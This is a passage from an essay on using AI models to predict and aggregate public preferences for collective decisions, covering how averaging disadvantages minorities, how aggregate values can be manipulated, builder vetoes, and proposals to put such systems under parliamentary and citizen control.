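2. Estimate how much weight the person gives to each feature, such as the number of victims or their ages.
3. Average everybody's weights to get one model of society's preferences.
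4. Use that model to choose when a new dilemma arises.

The visitors had chosen to come to the site, and many were young, educated men, so the average gave some groups too much weight and others too little. But Feffer, Heidari and Lipton described a problem in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) that a perfect sample wouldn't fix. They modelled a majority and a minority, with everyone in each group agreeing with one another. When the builder averaged everyone's preference weights, the minority got its way in a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the shortfall grew as the groups disagreed more.

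A simple version shows why. Suppose there are only two features, and draw each group's weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length. The average points somewhere between them, closer to the majority's arrow. If disputes of every kind are equally common, the minority wins a share of them equal to φ/θ, where θ is the angle between the two groups' arrows and φ is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average. For a minority that makes up a share *a* of the population:

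tan φ = *a* sin θ / (1 − *a* + *a* cos θ)

With a 30% minority, this gives:

| Angle between the groups' priorities | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° | 26% |
| 150° | 13% |

This is better than losing every vote, but the minority does worst when it disagrees most.

Feffer and colleagues also considered groups that misreport their preferences to pull the average their way. A stable outcome doesn't always exist in that case, but whenever each side settles on a fixed strategy, the majority wins every dispute. A perfect predictor would make exaggeration pointless, because it would work from people's real opinions.

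People with an interest in the result could still try to change the public's real opinions. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls this a major challenge that earlier work had overlooked. GCRI, the institute that published the paper, adds in its summary that someone could also change who belongs to the society, through fertility policy or genocide. Elections are open to both kinds of manipulation.

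Other rules would give a permanent minority more. A constitution can protect some rights from any vote. Bostrom's parliamentary model, as Arbital describes it, lets a group use much of its limited influence on the decision it cares about most. A lottery could pick one person's opinion to follow each time, so that a 30% minority would win about 30 disputes in 100. Feffer and colleagues discuss such a lottery as an alternative to averaging.

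Arbital's page includes a warning about lotteries, which it credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1% of people would use a win to do harm that is 100 times as bad as anybody else's win is good. The average result of the lottery is then:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is worse than nothing, so if the lottery were the fallback in a negotiation, the 1% could demand almost anything in return for doing no harm. The warning concerns an AI with power over everything, and a lottery between two lawful policies on life extension would be much safer. But any rule that sometimes lets the minority win must sometimes overrule the majority, so a builder who picks one takes a side in an old argument about how much a majority deserves.

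### Who may overturn the result

People could still have complaints about a predictor that got their own views right. A woman might agree that the model predicted her verdict correctly, but object that it didn't count her daughter, or that it used a rule under which her side always loses. An appeals office that only checked accuracy would dismiss both complaints.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the AI's planned future and answer only yes or no. Arbital describes a more elaborate check. The AI would work out what everyone on Earth would want after idealisation, and then what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each had contributed. The contributors' idealised selves could reject the plan based on everyone's wishes but not amend it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's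 idealised wishes that would lead them to act without concern for others if they had the power. A second rejection would shut the AI down.

This check is meant for emergencies, such as finding that 90% of humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves, and wanting one in that case is understandable. But it gives the builders a veto that nobody else has, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else. A government that buys a predictor from a company should ask whether the company has kept such a veto.

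### Whether prediction only moves the decision

A critic could say that prediction only moves the decision from whoever turns up to whoever writes the instructions, without giving it to the people. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

Real democratic processes have designers too. Somebody writes the referendum question, and somebody picks the experts who address a citizens' assembly. The United States gives every state two senators regardless of its population, and in 2000 and 2016 its voting system made the candidate with fewer popular votes president. So anyone who objects to a predictor because it has designers has to show that they have more control than the designers of real processes, or that the public has less influence over them.

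Control over a predictor would probably be more concentrated than control over an election. Legislators, courts and local officials share the design of an election, and rival parties watch the count. One company could make every choice for a predictor and then apply it to thousands of questions. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) similarly argues that when officials summarize public comments, their different biases are likely to cancel out, while the bias of a single AI model can affect everything it summarizes.

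A predictor could make its designers' choices easier to see. A ballot with one cross on it doesn't show how strongly the voter felt or what her second choice was, so nobody can recount an election under most other rules. The designers could publish the predictor's verdict on the treatment under a majority vote, under a rule that adds up how strongly people feel, and with or without future people, so everyone could see which choices changed the verdict. The company might prefer to keep these results secret, but a law could require it to publish them.

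Elections and predictors are harder to compare on how easily they can be corrected. A perfect predictor could detect overnight that someone had changed her mind, whereas a voter may have to wait four years to act on the change. But voters who dislike an electoral system can elect people who promise to change it, even if that often takes decades. They have no such power over a company that builds a predictor, and if predicted verdicts had also replaced elections, they would have no vote.

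The biggest difference is people's ability to refuse. A voter can stay home, spoil her ballot or join a boycott, and a very low turnout embarrasses a government. A perfect predictor would supply her verdict anyway. The builder could let people withdraw, but that would bring back the participation gap. If 20 of the 45 opponents in the 100-person example withdrew in protest, support for the treatment would rise from 55% to 69%.

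Yudkowsky expects his plan to stop harmlessly if the AI predicts that humans wouldn't want a machine to predict them. That is a sensible safeguard, but it protects people only if enough of them would object, and the builder has to decide how many is enough.

So the critic is right about a predictor that one company controls and nobody can refuse. The objection is much weaker against a predictor that publishes its results under several rules and only advises an elected parliament, because its designers would have less power than many people who already design elections.

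### Whether to keep language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions. They reviewed projects in which models summarised comments, looked for consensus, predicted people's preferences or moderated discussions. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. People with conflicting interests have to live together, so the losers of a decision need a reason to accept it.
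2. A procedure gives them one if it is fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge.
3. A majority vote meets that standard when a constitution protects basic rights and persistent minorities.
4. Language models don't meet it and perhaps never will. Nobody can inspect how a model gets from people's opinions to a result, running it again may give a different result, and people with a lot at stake have a reason to tamper with it.
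5. So language models should not settle disputes between competing interests.

They also object on grounds that don't depend on the models' faults. Even if AI representatives worked well, citizens who left politics to them would get no practice in it. Thompson and Wheeler made a similar argument about men voting on women's behalf. Those citizens also wouldn't change their minds through meeting people who disagreed with them.

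A defender of prediction can answer part of step 4 by proposing that a language model predict each verdict and that a separate program, short enough to print on one page, add them up. The losers could then check the addition, though they still couldn't check how the model had arrived at each verdict.

Some results from these projects are also encouraging. In *Generative Social Choice*, GPT-4 wrote statements about abortion policy and predicted how much participants would support them. Lazar and Manuali report that 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", but they argue that people might be harder to please if the statement were going to become law.

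Step 3 is weaker than it looks because, as Lazar and Manuali acknowledge, a permanent minority has little reason to accept another defeat. Constitutional protection helps if people have designed it well. Lazar and Manuali also concede that politicians often represent their voters badly and that AI agents could probably follow people's preferences more faithfully. They think the experiment is worth running, but they conclude that AI political representatives are a bad idea. They cite Burgess (2022) as more favourable.

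Lazar and Manuali disagree with Leike less than it first seems. Leike wanted simulated citizens mainly for small questions, and Lazar and Manuali agree that equality and authorisation matter much less for a chatbot's manners than for the power of the state. All three would want real people to decide whether the law should allow the treatment. They might disagree about questions in between, such as the detailed rules for licensing clinics.

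Lazar and Manuali would rather use language models in informal public debate, where the models could help people find, translate or simplify information. This would help a renter who couldn't follow a planning document, and nobody would have to estimate her verdict. Lazar and Manuali also think models could summarise public comments for governments once researchers have worked out what a good summary should contain. That is hard to reconcile with keeping models away from formal decisions, because if a minister reads only the summary, the model has affected which objections can influence the decision.

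### Putting the design under public control

If the builder's choices matter this much, the public could make some of them. In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for how much power an organisation has really handed to a democratic process. At the bottom, the organisation decides alone. Further up, it takes advice from the process, and near the top it must do what the process decides.

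Early experiments rank low on that scale. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a model on the results. But the organisers chose the participants and removed some of their suggestions, and nothing obliged Anthropic to use the model. HABERMOLT, launched in 2026, lets users correct what their own agents say, but that alone doesn't give them control over whose opinions count or how the platform combines them.

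A parliament could go further and ask a citizens' assembly to choose who counts and which aggregation rule to use. Baum's problem would then come back, because somebody has to design the assembly. A parliament is still a better starting point than a software company, because voters can remove a parliament that sets up a biased assembly.

Parliament would also have to fix the rules before anybody ran the model on the question, and keep the interested parties away from it until then. Arbital argues that people who expect different answers can still agree on a method while nobody knows what it will produce, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on an experiment. A perfect predictor makes this harder, because anyone with access could run it privately, see which rule gave the answer they wanted, and then argue for that rule on principle.

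Parliament could also make the builder report the verdict under several reasonable rules, and rely on the verdict only where every rule gave the same result. In the 100-person example, a majority of living people would approve the treatment, summing the intensity of preferences would lead to refusal, and future people's votes could go either way, so the question would have to go to a real vote.
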